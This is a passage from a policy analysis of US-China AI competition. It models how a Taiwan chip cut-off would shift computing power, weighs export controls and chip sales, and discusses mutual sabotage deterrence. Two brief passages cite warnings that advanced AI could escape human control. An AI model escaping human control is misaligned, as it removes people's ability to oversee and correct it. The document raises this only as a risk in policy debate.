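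The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall because the United States starts with a much larger stock and so has more chips to retire each year. In the first year of a cut-off, American companies would retire 3.8 million H100-equivalents and receive 1.2 million, while China would retire half a million and receive 1.5 million. The American stock would shrink a little and China's would grow by almost a fifth, even though China's factories would produce far less than the United States was buying before.

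A short crisis would change the balance much less. If a blockade stopped deliveries for seven months of 2027 and they then returned to normal, American companies would end the year with about 54 million H100-equivalents, a third less than the 82 million they would otherwise have. But China would also miss seven months of foreign chips, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be 7.6 to one, slightly higher than when the blockade began.

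### Which input matters most

Control of Taiwan's output matters far more than any other factor. If China had all of it, China would match the United States in computing power in a year. If China had a quarter of it and the United States had none, the American lead would fall to 2.9 after one year and 1.2 after three.

If nobody gets Taiwanese chips, the ratio after three years depends most on what Chinese factories can make. The next table shows how the ratio changes when one assumption changes, starting from the case in which Taiwanese supply stops and 10% of chips are retired each year. The starting ratio is 3.1.

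| Changed assumption | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|
| Chinese factories make twice as much | 2.0 |
| Chinese factories make half as much | 4.3 |
| American companies get twice as many new chips | 3.9 |
| American companies get half as many new chips | 2.7 |
| China starts with 4.6 million H100-equivalents | 3.3 |
| China starts with 6 million H100-equivalents | 3.0 |
| 20% of chips retire each year | 2.8 |

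Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory would matter more in a long crisis. As long as American companies can buy tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, another two million from Chinese factories does little to reduce the American lead. In the first year after a cut-off, those two million would be more than American companies could buy in total.

Counting computing power in H100-equivalents somewhat favours the United States, because the unit measures arithmetic. When a model writes a long answer, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory, and Huawei's chips are relatively better at that. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 to have the memory bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s, but the arithmetic capacity of about one million. China's new supply would therefore count for more in serving users than the ratios suggest.

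In the first year, rented chips matter more than new production. If China loses access to them, the American lead immediately grows from 7:1 to 9:1, before Chinese production begins to reduce it. How much China rents is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. Chinese companies cannot plausibly be renting all of them. If they were, the American lead would now be only about 3:1, and cutting off their access would raise it to 9:1.

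Nobody can switch off chips from abroad once China has imported them. IFP estimates that the export rule of January 2026 could permit sales of up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia H200s. If another million H200s reached China just before Taiwan's supply stopped, and China could then no longer smuggle or rent chips, the American lead after one year would be 6.2 instead of 7.4. American companies could make up for such a sale in peacetime with about a month and a half of purchases at the 2027 rate, but they could not do so during a cut-off.

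### What the model leaves out

**Korean memory.** The model assumes that South Korea can keep shipping HBM. If it could not, American companies would depend on Micron's HBM, and some of Micron's factories are in Asia too. The loss would hurt China more in the case where it controls Taiwan's factories. Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM is about a 73rd of Nvidia's supply in 2026 and, on Epoch AI's forecast, an 11th in 2028. If captured factories made Nvidia's designs with only that much memory, they could produce roughly

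23 million ÷ 73 ≈ 0.3 million H100-equivalents at 2026 levels

100 million ÷ 11 ≈ 9 million at 2028 levels

With two million in 2027 and nine million in 2028, the United States would still have about 2.4 times China's compute after two years, compared with 0.5 times in the table's case with Korean memory. China would therefore need both Taiwan's factories and Korea's memory to overtake the United States quickly, and South Korea is an American ally.

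In a wider war, the United States could blockade China or persuade Japan and the Netherlands to stop all supplies to Chinese chip factories. China's chip output would then fall below the model's figures. The war could also damage the American economy so badly that companies could not pay for new data centres, but this would matter less if there were few chips to put in them.

**Attacks on factories.** If the United States destroyed China's chip factories and China could no longer smuggle or rent chips, the American lead in computing power would rise to about 12 to one after three years. If China also disabled American factories, both countries' stocks of computing power would decline at the same rate and the ratio would stay at about nine to one.

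An attack that destroyed half of the computing power in American data centres and none of China's would immediately reduce the American lead from 7.2 times China's stock to 3.6 times. Three years without Taiwanese chips would have a similar effect. Data centres would be more valuable targets after a cut-off than before it because neither side could replace what it lost. Attackers could also disable a data centre without hitting the chips by cutting its electricity, but only for as long as the power was out.

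Governments at war might give all available chips to one developer. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. If that still holds, they have at most about 5.3 million H100-equivalents each on average. A Chinese laboratory given all 4.2 million in China would come fairly close. The American government could also pool its chips, and with 38 million to distribute, it could supply several laboratories of that size. Pooling would therefore give China an advantage only if the United States did not do the same.

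### Two earlier attempts to answer the question

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a war could come before American or Chinese leaders take advanced AI very seriously. It criticises AI forecasts for treating a conflict over Taiwan mainly as a result of the AI race. Its author is unsure who would come out ahead, but suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its lead, because both countries depend heavily on Taiwan and Washington would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and act against smuggling in a war.

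The arithmetic above supports this for the first two years, except that American supply in the first year would be worse than the post implies. The post says American companies would have TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel can make, but it does not mention that the Arizona wafers go to Taiwan for packaging. The two estimates of recovery it cites differ widely, from other firms catching up with TSMC in 20 months to world production of microprocessors falling to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Even if American companies received no new chips, they would still have 2.3 times China's compute after three years.

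Its most useful point is that Taiwan's output might become subject to negotiation. To end a blockade, Washington might loosen its export controls or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. An American government that did not think AI especially important might consider this a minor concession. Suppose a settlement gave China a quarter of Taiwan's output at the 2026 level and the United States the rest. After three years, the American lead in computing power would be about 3.3 to one, nearly the same as after three years with no Taiwanese chips. But both countries would have far more computing power, so Washington might well prefer the settlement even though its lead would be no larger.

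Another LessWrong contributor built a model in 2025 that combines an invasion of Taiwan with the theft of model weights. It uses the fictional companies of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race to superhuman AI. In the model, the American company, OpenBrain, starts in May 2025 with nearly nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of five. An invasion cuts America's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. Both governments merge their AI companies, which multiplies the compute of each country's leading company by 2.5. In January 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model.

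In one version, progress depends on the square root of compute, so four times as many chips only double its speed. The combination of war and theft then leaves the United States with a lead of three months if the invasion comes in March 2026, or eight months if it comes in November 2026. In another version, progress is proportional to compute, and the March invasion results in a tie after 37 months.

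Both dates have passed without an invasion. A more basic problem is that the model assumes a war would leave both countries with only their own chips, yet DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If China's present stock of 5.3 million H100-equivalents grew that fast, China would need about 21 million new ones in 2027, when its factories may make one million. At that pace China would overtake the United States in about 14 months, so the growth assumption explains much of why the United States fares badly in the model.

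The simulation also overstates the benefit of theft. On the day of the theft, it raises DeepCent's total past progress to OpenBrain's level. Stolen weights would let a Chinese company run the model, but they would not include the American company's training methods, failed experiments or engineers' experience. The simulation's assumption would be closer to correct if the thief also took all the research.

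### A theft just before the cut-off

Despite these faults in the model, analysing theft and a cut-off together makes sense, because a cut-off would keep stolen weights useful for longer. American developers would normally train a better AI system within months, but without new chips they would take longer.

*AI 2027* assumes that about half of past progress in AI came from more compute and half from better methods. On that assumption, American developers would advance at about half their usual speed once their compute stopped growing. If a theft had wiped out a six-month lead, they would need a year instead of six months to rebuild it.

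The delay could be longer, because researchers also use new chips to look for better methods. But American companies could shorten it by moving chips from advertising and consumer services to research. They would have more chips to move than China, where chips were already scarce before the crisis.

China would have enough chips to use stolen AI technology. Even a service producing ten trillion tokens a day might need only about 460,000 H100s, or 11% of the computing power inside China. One company would struggle to supply that much, but a government that had taken control of the country's data centres could manage it.

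The United States would then have lost its lead in models but not in compute. After one year, it would have seven times as many chips as China could still use, so it could run seven times as many copies of the same model, or many more experiments to improve it. That advantage would matter more if the models could do much of the research themselves, because more chips would then mean more researchers. China would have to find better methods, steal again or wait for its own factories to produce more chips.

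## Whether the AI race makes war over Taiwan more likely

Three years without Taiwanese chips would leave American companies with about a ninth of the computing power they could otherwise expect. A Chinese government that feared American AI might therefore see an attack on Taiwan's chip factories as a way to slow American progress. China needs those factories too, though, and people have long argued that this will keep it from attacking them. The AI race probably makes war somewhat more likely, because China would have less to lose from one and might have more to gain. But Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, and there is little public evidence that it expects the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI soon.

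### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), a University of Trier paper, credits it to the journalist Craig Addison. In this view, China holds back because a war would cut off chips that its industry needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan because its industry needs them too. The confidential industry study of 2022 supports the point about China, since it forecast that a cut-off would hurt China even more than the United States. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that the study predicted the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression.

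Beijing's choice can be written as a simple sum:

net gain from force = value of unification + harm to American AI − loss of Taiwan's chips − other costs of war

The silicon shield works if losing Taiwan's chips would turn a war that otherwise benefits China into a net loss. For that to happen, China must depend on Taiwan's factories, have no good substitute, and lose access to them in a war. Chinese leaders must also expect to keep that access if they keep the peace, because the threat of losing it can't deter them if it is already gone.

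Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued around 2022 that chips are a weak reason for China either to invade Taiwan or to hold back. China could not run captured factories without foreign supplies, but it might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing its chance of unification.

### How an American lead could invite an attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an essay for the national security website Lawfare, argue that the AI race could turn Taiwan's factories from a protection into a liability. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a similar case in February 2025. The argument runs as follows:

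1. Export controls cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, so China has less to lose if the factories stop.
2. American AI developers still depend on those factories.
3. Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is close to AI that would give it a decisive advantage.
4. They conclude that China cannot catch up in time by other means.
5. They disable the factories, or use force against Taiwan sooner than they otherwise would.

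In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson argues that waiting has made sense for China because its military and industrial strength has grown relative to America's every year. Waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States were about to develop AI that mattered in war and China could not. In *TSMC Risk*, from early 2026, he adds that China would not need to invade, since missiles could destroy Taiwan's chip factories.

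Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so an attack would do more damage to American AI before then than after. A Communist Party congress in late 2027 and elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028 fall in the same period. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision, and they list several reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces.

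### What China would still lose

Export controls have reduced China's stake in Taiwan's factories less than this argument implies. American-designed chips, most of which TSMC makes, will probably still provide most of China's compute in 2027. China also buys many Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other goods.

China's stake in Taiwan's chip industry is shrinking, however, and Washington is not the only cause. Taiwan's government considered barring AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China as part of its trade talks with the United States, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026) reports that Beijing has consulted companies about stopping foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. China's draft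 export-control list from October covers 23 AI technologies, including chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Thompson also points to older kinds of chips, for which China is building many factories. American companies have little reason to build them as long as TSMC sells the chips cheaply. If TSMC stopped production, the United States would lose basic chips for cars and appliances that China could increasingly make for itself.

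### What an attack would gain

Even after those three years, the United States would have about three times as much compute as China. A war would therefore be hard to justify if Beijing mainly wants to overtake the United States, but easier to justify if it fears what American developers could build with nine times as many chips.

The temptation would also depend on timing, and would be greatest if Beijing thought a decisive breakthrough was a few years off. If American companies were within months of one, they might still achieve it with the chips they already had, and if it were ten years away, China would have time to develop its own chips.

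Waiting has advantages for China even during those years. If Chinese chip production grows quickly towards 2030, China would cope much better with a later cut-off, but so would the United States once it could package chips in Arizona.

A missile attack on Taiwan's chip factories alone seems especially unattractive for Beijing. It would start a war and cut off China's own supply of Taiwanese chips without bringing the island under Beijing's control, so the harm to American AI would have to justify the attack by itself. AI is more likely to affect when Beijing uses force, or how it treats the factories once a conflict has begun, than to cause a war by itself.

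### Whether Beijing expects a decisive American lead

Chinese leaders regard AI as important. In January 2026 Xi called it "epoch-making", though he compared it with quantum computing and biotechnology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described it as the main battleground in China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

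Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority in the Party's technology planning. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the opposite view, that Beijing is instead pursuing long-term development goals. A 2026 article in The Wire China argues that Beijing's focus on economic uses of AI does not mean China has no interest in AGI.

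The Chinese government's five-year plan of March 2026 does little to settle the matter. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a translation of the plan that calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". But commenters on an online forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, note that the Chinese phrase has appeared in official AI plans since 2017 and may just mean "general-purpose AI". The phrase takes up less than half a sentence of the roughly 140-page plan.

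Wanting AGI is different from fearing that the United States will get it first and use it against China. The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence of that fear. Chinese officials worry that the United States could use Mythos to find software flaws and attack Chinese interests, according to two people cited in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Their fear is of a particular weapon, and the founder of the Chinese security company 360 responded by calling for a Chinese equivalent. In a September essay, Chen ranked threats to social stability first among the dangers of AI and cyberthreats second, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*.

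The Party journal *Qiushi* went further in November, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the danger it described was AI escaping human control, which would be a threat whichever country built it. In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

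China's chip purchases are better evidence of Beijing's expectations than these statements. Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and at first blocked imports of the H200. If it had expected the United States to gain a decisive lead within a year or two, it would presumably have wanted every chip it could get. But Beijing may have felt able to refuse these chips because Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad. The American rule of November 2026 will make renting them harder.

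Chinese leaders could also change their minds about AGI quickly. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, worries that if they come to believe in it late, they will find it harder to catch up, which could lead them to make dangerous decisions.

### A political aim that predates the AI race

Sherry Hsiao argued for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026 that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing. China wanted unification long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. When he met Trump in May, he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". Hsiao adds that a government hoping to seize Taiwan's chip production would be unlikely to plan to stop its own companies from using it.

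Meanwhile, American dependence on Taiwanese chipmaking has grown. TSMC makes even OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that factories in Arizona, which face shortages of labour and water, will make a meaningful difference soon enough.

Her evidence counts strongly against the fear that China would invade to own the factories, but less against Thompson's argument, which requires only that Beijing want to deny them to the United States. If China is learning to do without TSMC while American developers need it more, the harm an attack on TSMC would do to the United States relative to China is growing. Beijing's desire for unification is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why a war would come in one year rather than another, but changes in what Beijing would gain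 or lose by using force could.

### Whether supply chains deter war

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, argues that a country's total trade matters less for deterrence than its dependence on goods it cannot replace. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe, and redirected its exports afterwards. Imperial Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields because an army that controls an oil field controls the oil. But a chip factory depends on foreign suppliers, so China could capture one and still be unable to make chips.

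They compare this network to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields, and say their own published research on trade and conflict supports the idea. The historical cases are less convincing, because they involve wars over goods that an invader could seize or sell elsewhere. No comparable case shows a government abandoning a war because it would lose a supplier it could not replace. The argument also gives no reason why China would refrain from destroying factories that it could not capture in working order.

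Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. They use his argument to criticize American policy, saying that each new export control gives China less reason to expect future access and more reason to replace its foreign suppliers. They concede that someone who thinks the danger of war is high now but will be low later might reasonably prefer the short-term technological lead that controls bring.

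### Fighting for chips

The silicon shield also depends on American willingness to defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that this willingness could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans. He thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona could come to look like a bribe for American protection.

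Pham and Scholten expect nearly the opposite, that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make its own chips. Both views could be right at different times. The new Arizona factories add to the American stake in Taiwan while their wafers still go there for packaging, but they could later replace much of what Taiwan supplies.

Goldstein is right that chips are a poor reason to enter a war that has already started, because fighting around the island would stop deliveries within days and an American victory might recover only damaged factories. Chips are a better reason to prevent the war, but an American threat to defend the factories is less believable if Beijing thinks Washington would see no point in fighting once they were gone.

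### Factories in America and chips for China

The views lead to different policies. Not every writer makes a recommendation on both subjects, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Moving production to the United States | Selling chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon shield | Gives America less reason to defend Taiwan | Gives China more to lose |
| Powers-Riggs and Bresnick | Makes an attack less rewarding in the end, but could tempt Beijing to act first | Restores part of China's stake |
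| Thompson | Necessary, with large subsidies | Sell the best chips and open TSMC to Chinese designers |
| Hsiao | Useful, but perhaps too late | Does little to change Beijing's aim |
| Pham and Scholten | Spread factories among allies without copying the whole supply chain at home | Keep controls narrow, with clear conditions for lifting them |
| Goldstein | Welcome, if it brings no duty to defend Taiwan | Matters little, since chips do not justify a war |

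Thompson's plan is the most specific. He would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking equipment. China would then depend on Taiwan for chips again, and its own factories would fall further behind. He admits that this would free China to advance in AI.

The price could be high. If China had 5.3 million more H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, twice what it can use now, the American lead would be

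38 million ÷ 10.6 million ≈ 3.6

That is only slightly better than the lead after three years without Taiwanese chips. The extra chips would amount to just 11% of what American companies could expect to buy in 2027. If Washington cared only about the ratio, it would be accepting with certainty most of the loss it hoped to avoid. But a war would do far more damage than shrinking the American lead. The industry study estimated that the United States would lose 11% of its output, or about $3.3 trillion, so each percentage point taken off the probability of a cut-off would be worth about $33 billion, before counting any lives.

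It is uncertain whether the sales would make war less likely. Nvidia chips already in China would keep working after a war began, and Beijing could stockpile them beforehand, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory. Letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC would probably make China more dependent than the sales would, because SMIC could not simply take over designs made for TSMC's processes. However, Beijing would have to allow this, and it is considering a ban.

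The tighter equipment ban is easier to defend. It would keep China dependent in peacetime, and would also help the United States if war came anyway, because the American lead after a long cut-off depends heavily on how much Chinese factories can make. But a stricter ban risks pushing China to develop its own machines sooner, which Thompson acknowledges and Pham and Scholten emphasise.

### What to look for in Beijing

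A Chinese ban on using TSMC would show that Washington cannot force China to depend on Taiwan. Beijing's motive would still be unclear, because a government that cared only about self-sufficiency would adopt the same ban as one preparing for war.

The timing of military pressure is more informative. China held large exercises in August 2022 in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it held no comparable exercises in response to the first broad American chip controls two months later. That pattern fits Hsiao's view that politics drives Beijing's behaviour. The argument of Powers-Riggs and Bresnick would look much stronger if China began a major exercise or started inspecting ships after an American AI breakthrough or a new chip rule, without political provocation from Taipei.

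Beijing's response to losing access to rented chips will be another sign of whether the AI race is making war more likely. If it lets companies buy more from Nvidia, it still hopes to catch up through trade and has something to lose in a war. A sudden effort to stockpile memory, spare parts and foreign chips would be harder to interpret, since companies also stockpile when they expect new controls. Stockpiling would be more alarming if senior leaders were also saying that China must not let the United States reach AGI first.

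## Whether China's frontier AI development can be restrained

Fear of American AI could make Beijing more willing to use force, so any attempt to hold China back carries some risk. Export controls and better security can probably delay Chinese AI by some months, but they are unlikely to hold it below a fixed level for long. An agreement that limits both countries could in principle do more. The two governments began talks on AI in September 2026, but they have announced no limits on chips or models, and each would struggle to verify the other's compliance.

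### Delay, cap and mutual limit

People who argue about restraining China often have different goals in mind. One is a delay, in which China reaches each level of capability some months later than it otherwise would. Another is a cap, which keeps Chinese AI below a particular level, such as the ability to do AI research without people, for as long as the policy lasts. A third is a mutual limit, which binds both countries by agreement and requires each to have a way to check on the other.

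Export controls can delay China much more easily than they can cap it, because methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, China's physical compute would have to halve just as fast for its effective compute to stay the same. From about 5.3 million H100-equivalents now, it would have to fall in two years to

5.3 million × (1/2)^(24 ÷ 8) ≈ 660,000

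Export controls can keep China behind the advancing American frontier, but they cannot stop it from eventually passing any fixed level of AI capability. Most of the chips are already in data centres and will keep working for years, and running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in less than two years.

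### Denial

Supporters of denial want the largest lead the United States can get. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted that goal in 2022 when he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*).

The best argument for denying China chips is that it limits what China gains by every other route. ChinaTalk points out that even a distilled or stolen model needs chips to serve large numbers of users. Feith adds that the gap between individual US and Chinese chips is growing, in significant part because of the controls. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

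US export controls are hard to enforce. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, officials cannot effectively track AI chips at scale, and companies in countries with looser rules can sell what American companies may not. The November 2026 rule on rented compute could delay China by about six months if it stopped a little over half of the renting. But the rule exempts recommender systems, and Chris McGuire, a technology analyst who favours tight controls, told ChinaTalk that this exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if officials read it broadly.

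Controls also take time to work. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that China had imported before the stricter rules of October 2023. The delay should be shorter now because the stock of chips is growing so fast that old chips soon make up only a small part of what a leading developer needs.

A more serious problem is that Chinese developers who lose access to chips have more reason to steal model weights and research secrets. ChinaTalk asks whether attempted thefts will increase now that renting chips is harder, and concludes that American laboratories need better security than before. Without that security, denying China chips might reduce its compute but leave the American lead in models no safer.

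### Adaptation

Critics of the controls reply that China will adapt, because restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips and Chinese researchers a reason to get more out of the chips they have. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* lists faster Chinese self-reliance and weaker American companies among the risks that critics see in overly broad restrictions. China is also well placed to adapt. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points to China's protected home market and vast production capacity, and argues that the United States can match that scale only together with its allies.

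Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who counted "forks", the copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of Chinese large language model projects rose by 0.143 per project, or about one extra copy every seven weeks. Forks of American projects rose by only 0.012. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

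This is an association, and the controls may not have caused it. Jin and colleagues note that China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 already made technological self-reliance a national priority, well before the broad chip controls. Chinese companies also released several popular open models in the same years, which would have attracted developers anyway. Better methods also help American developers, who can read the same research and apply it using many more chips.

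Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the related argument that no lead in AI lasts, because capabilities spread within months. As evidence, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, although such percentages are a poor guide to how many months China lags. Abiri is arguing against governments dropping safety rules to win the race, and the argument has less force against chip controls. Even a lead of a few months could be long enough to test a dangerous model before anyone else has one.

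Because China adapts to export controls, they are very unlikely to cap its frontier AI development permanently. They could more plausibly delay it, since Chinese factories need years to replace what the controls cut off.

### Managed sales

Phillips-Robins and Tan assume that the United States will sell China some chips, and ask how it could do so without losing its lead. They propose that American companies sell only chips no better than the best that Chinese companies make in commercial quantities, and that the government limit the number sold so that total American compute stays about eight or nine times China's.

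Such sales would let Nvidia compete with Huawei for Chinese customers without giving China every improvement in American chips. Critics cited in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* fear that American companies could finance the Chinese AI that replaces them.

Limiting how many chips China can buy matters more than limiting how good they are. China is short of chips mainly because its factories cannot make enough of them, so another million would help it a great deal even if they were no better than Huawei's. The January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that this could allow sales of two million chips, which would cut the American lead from 7.2 to one to about 5.2 to one.

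John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wants a stricter rule, under which Washington would approve sales only while total American compute was at least ten times China's. The rule's effect depends on which chips officials count. America's lead in owned compute was fourteen to one at the end of 2025, so the rule would have let China buy about 400,000 more H100-equivalents. But counting smuggled and rented chips cuts the lead to five to one, and the rule would then have banned all sales.

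Officials would also have to estimate Chinese production, which is difficult. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to publish an estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a mistake would then affect a year's worth of orders, and that the chips would stay in use long after the estimate was corrected. They suggest choosing a cautious ratio if underestimating China seems the greater danger.

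Even a perfectly enforced ratio would be a delay and not a cap. If American compute grows 2.5 times a year and China always has a tenth as much, China reaches each American total after

12 × log 10 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 30 months

Its models would lag by much less than that, because methods improve and Chinese developers copy.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

How much a delay matters depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A few months could decide the race if the first country whose models can build their own successors gains a decisive lead, but they matter much less if the benefits arrive gradually. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats this as the basic disagreement over American controls. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect a decisive moment, while Jensen Huang and others see ordinary technical progress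 and want to keep China dependent on American chips.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, compared two policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the US government would enforce its rules on renting and smuggling chips and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The figures are the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies.

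| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese factories would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in every column. The adaptation argument is that strict controls would make the factories grow faster. If strict controls caused the fast growth, and continued sales would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead before 2030, but China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry than if sales had continued.

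As a rough estimate from these ratios, strict controls would extend the US lead in models by nearly six months in 2030 if Chinese growth is slow and by about two and a half months if it is fast. This assumes that each doubling of the compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply. The delay would be useful if those months matter, but it would come nowhere near capping China's AI development.

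Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably commit to neither policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence within the White House keeps shifting. Rhodium adds that both policies require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first. Otherwise, Chinese companies would have little reason to rent on American terms.

### How far the United States could slow down

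Some Americans want to slow AI development for safety reasons. Rhodium Group describes the view of those who also favour strict controls: if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. A simple formula gives the time available:

months until China draws level = lead in months ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

Both paces are fractions of today's speed. With a lead of six months, American developers could work at half speed for

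6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

before China caught up. China would probably slow down as well, because it would have fewer new American results to copy. If its pace fell to three-quarters of today's, the time would double to 24 months.

A slowdown can safely last only as long as the lead that the United States can protect. If Chinese hackers stole the best American model on the first day, the lead would be gone. Better security at the laboratories would give them more time for safety work and a longer lead over China.

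*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) questions whether protecting the American lead should come first. It describes three dangers in a race to build AI far beyond human ability: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI whoever won. For someone who thinks loss of control is likely, slowing down could be worth losing the whole lead. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small, or that a Chinese lead would be worse, has good reason to put the American lead first and slow down only as far as that lead allows.

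### Threats of sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back.

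Sabotage is an attractive means of restraint because it doesn't require governments to trust each other. A government that cannot verify an agreement might still be able to damage a data centre, because data centres are large, fragile and in known places.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Cyberattacks might not stop a well-defended project. Attacking data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Still, Rendall and colleagues can imagine a government risking nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

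The threat also needs a clear trigger. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Progress in AI comes through many experiments in many data centres, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. One government might regard a training run as routine while the other regarded it as a bid for dominance. If a rival attacked too early, it could start a war over a project that posed no threat. If it waited until the evidence was clear, the model might already exist in several copies, and destroying the data centre that trained it would achieve little.

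Deterrence has another drawback as a way for Washington to restrain China, because the country in the lead would normally reach any red line first, and the United States currently leads. If mutual threats worked, Beijing could block American AI development before Washington could block China's. This may appeal to people who want both countries to stop, but it would not protect an American lead.

### The US-China dialogue

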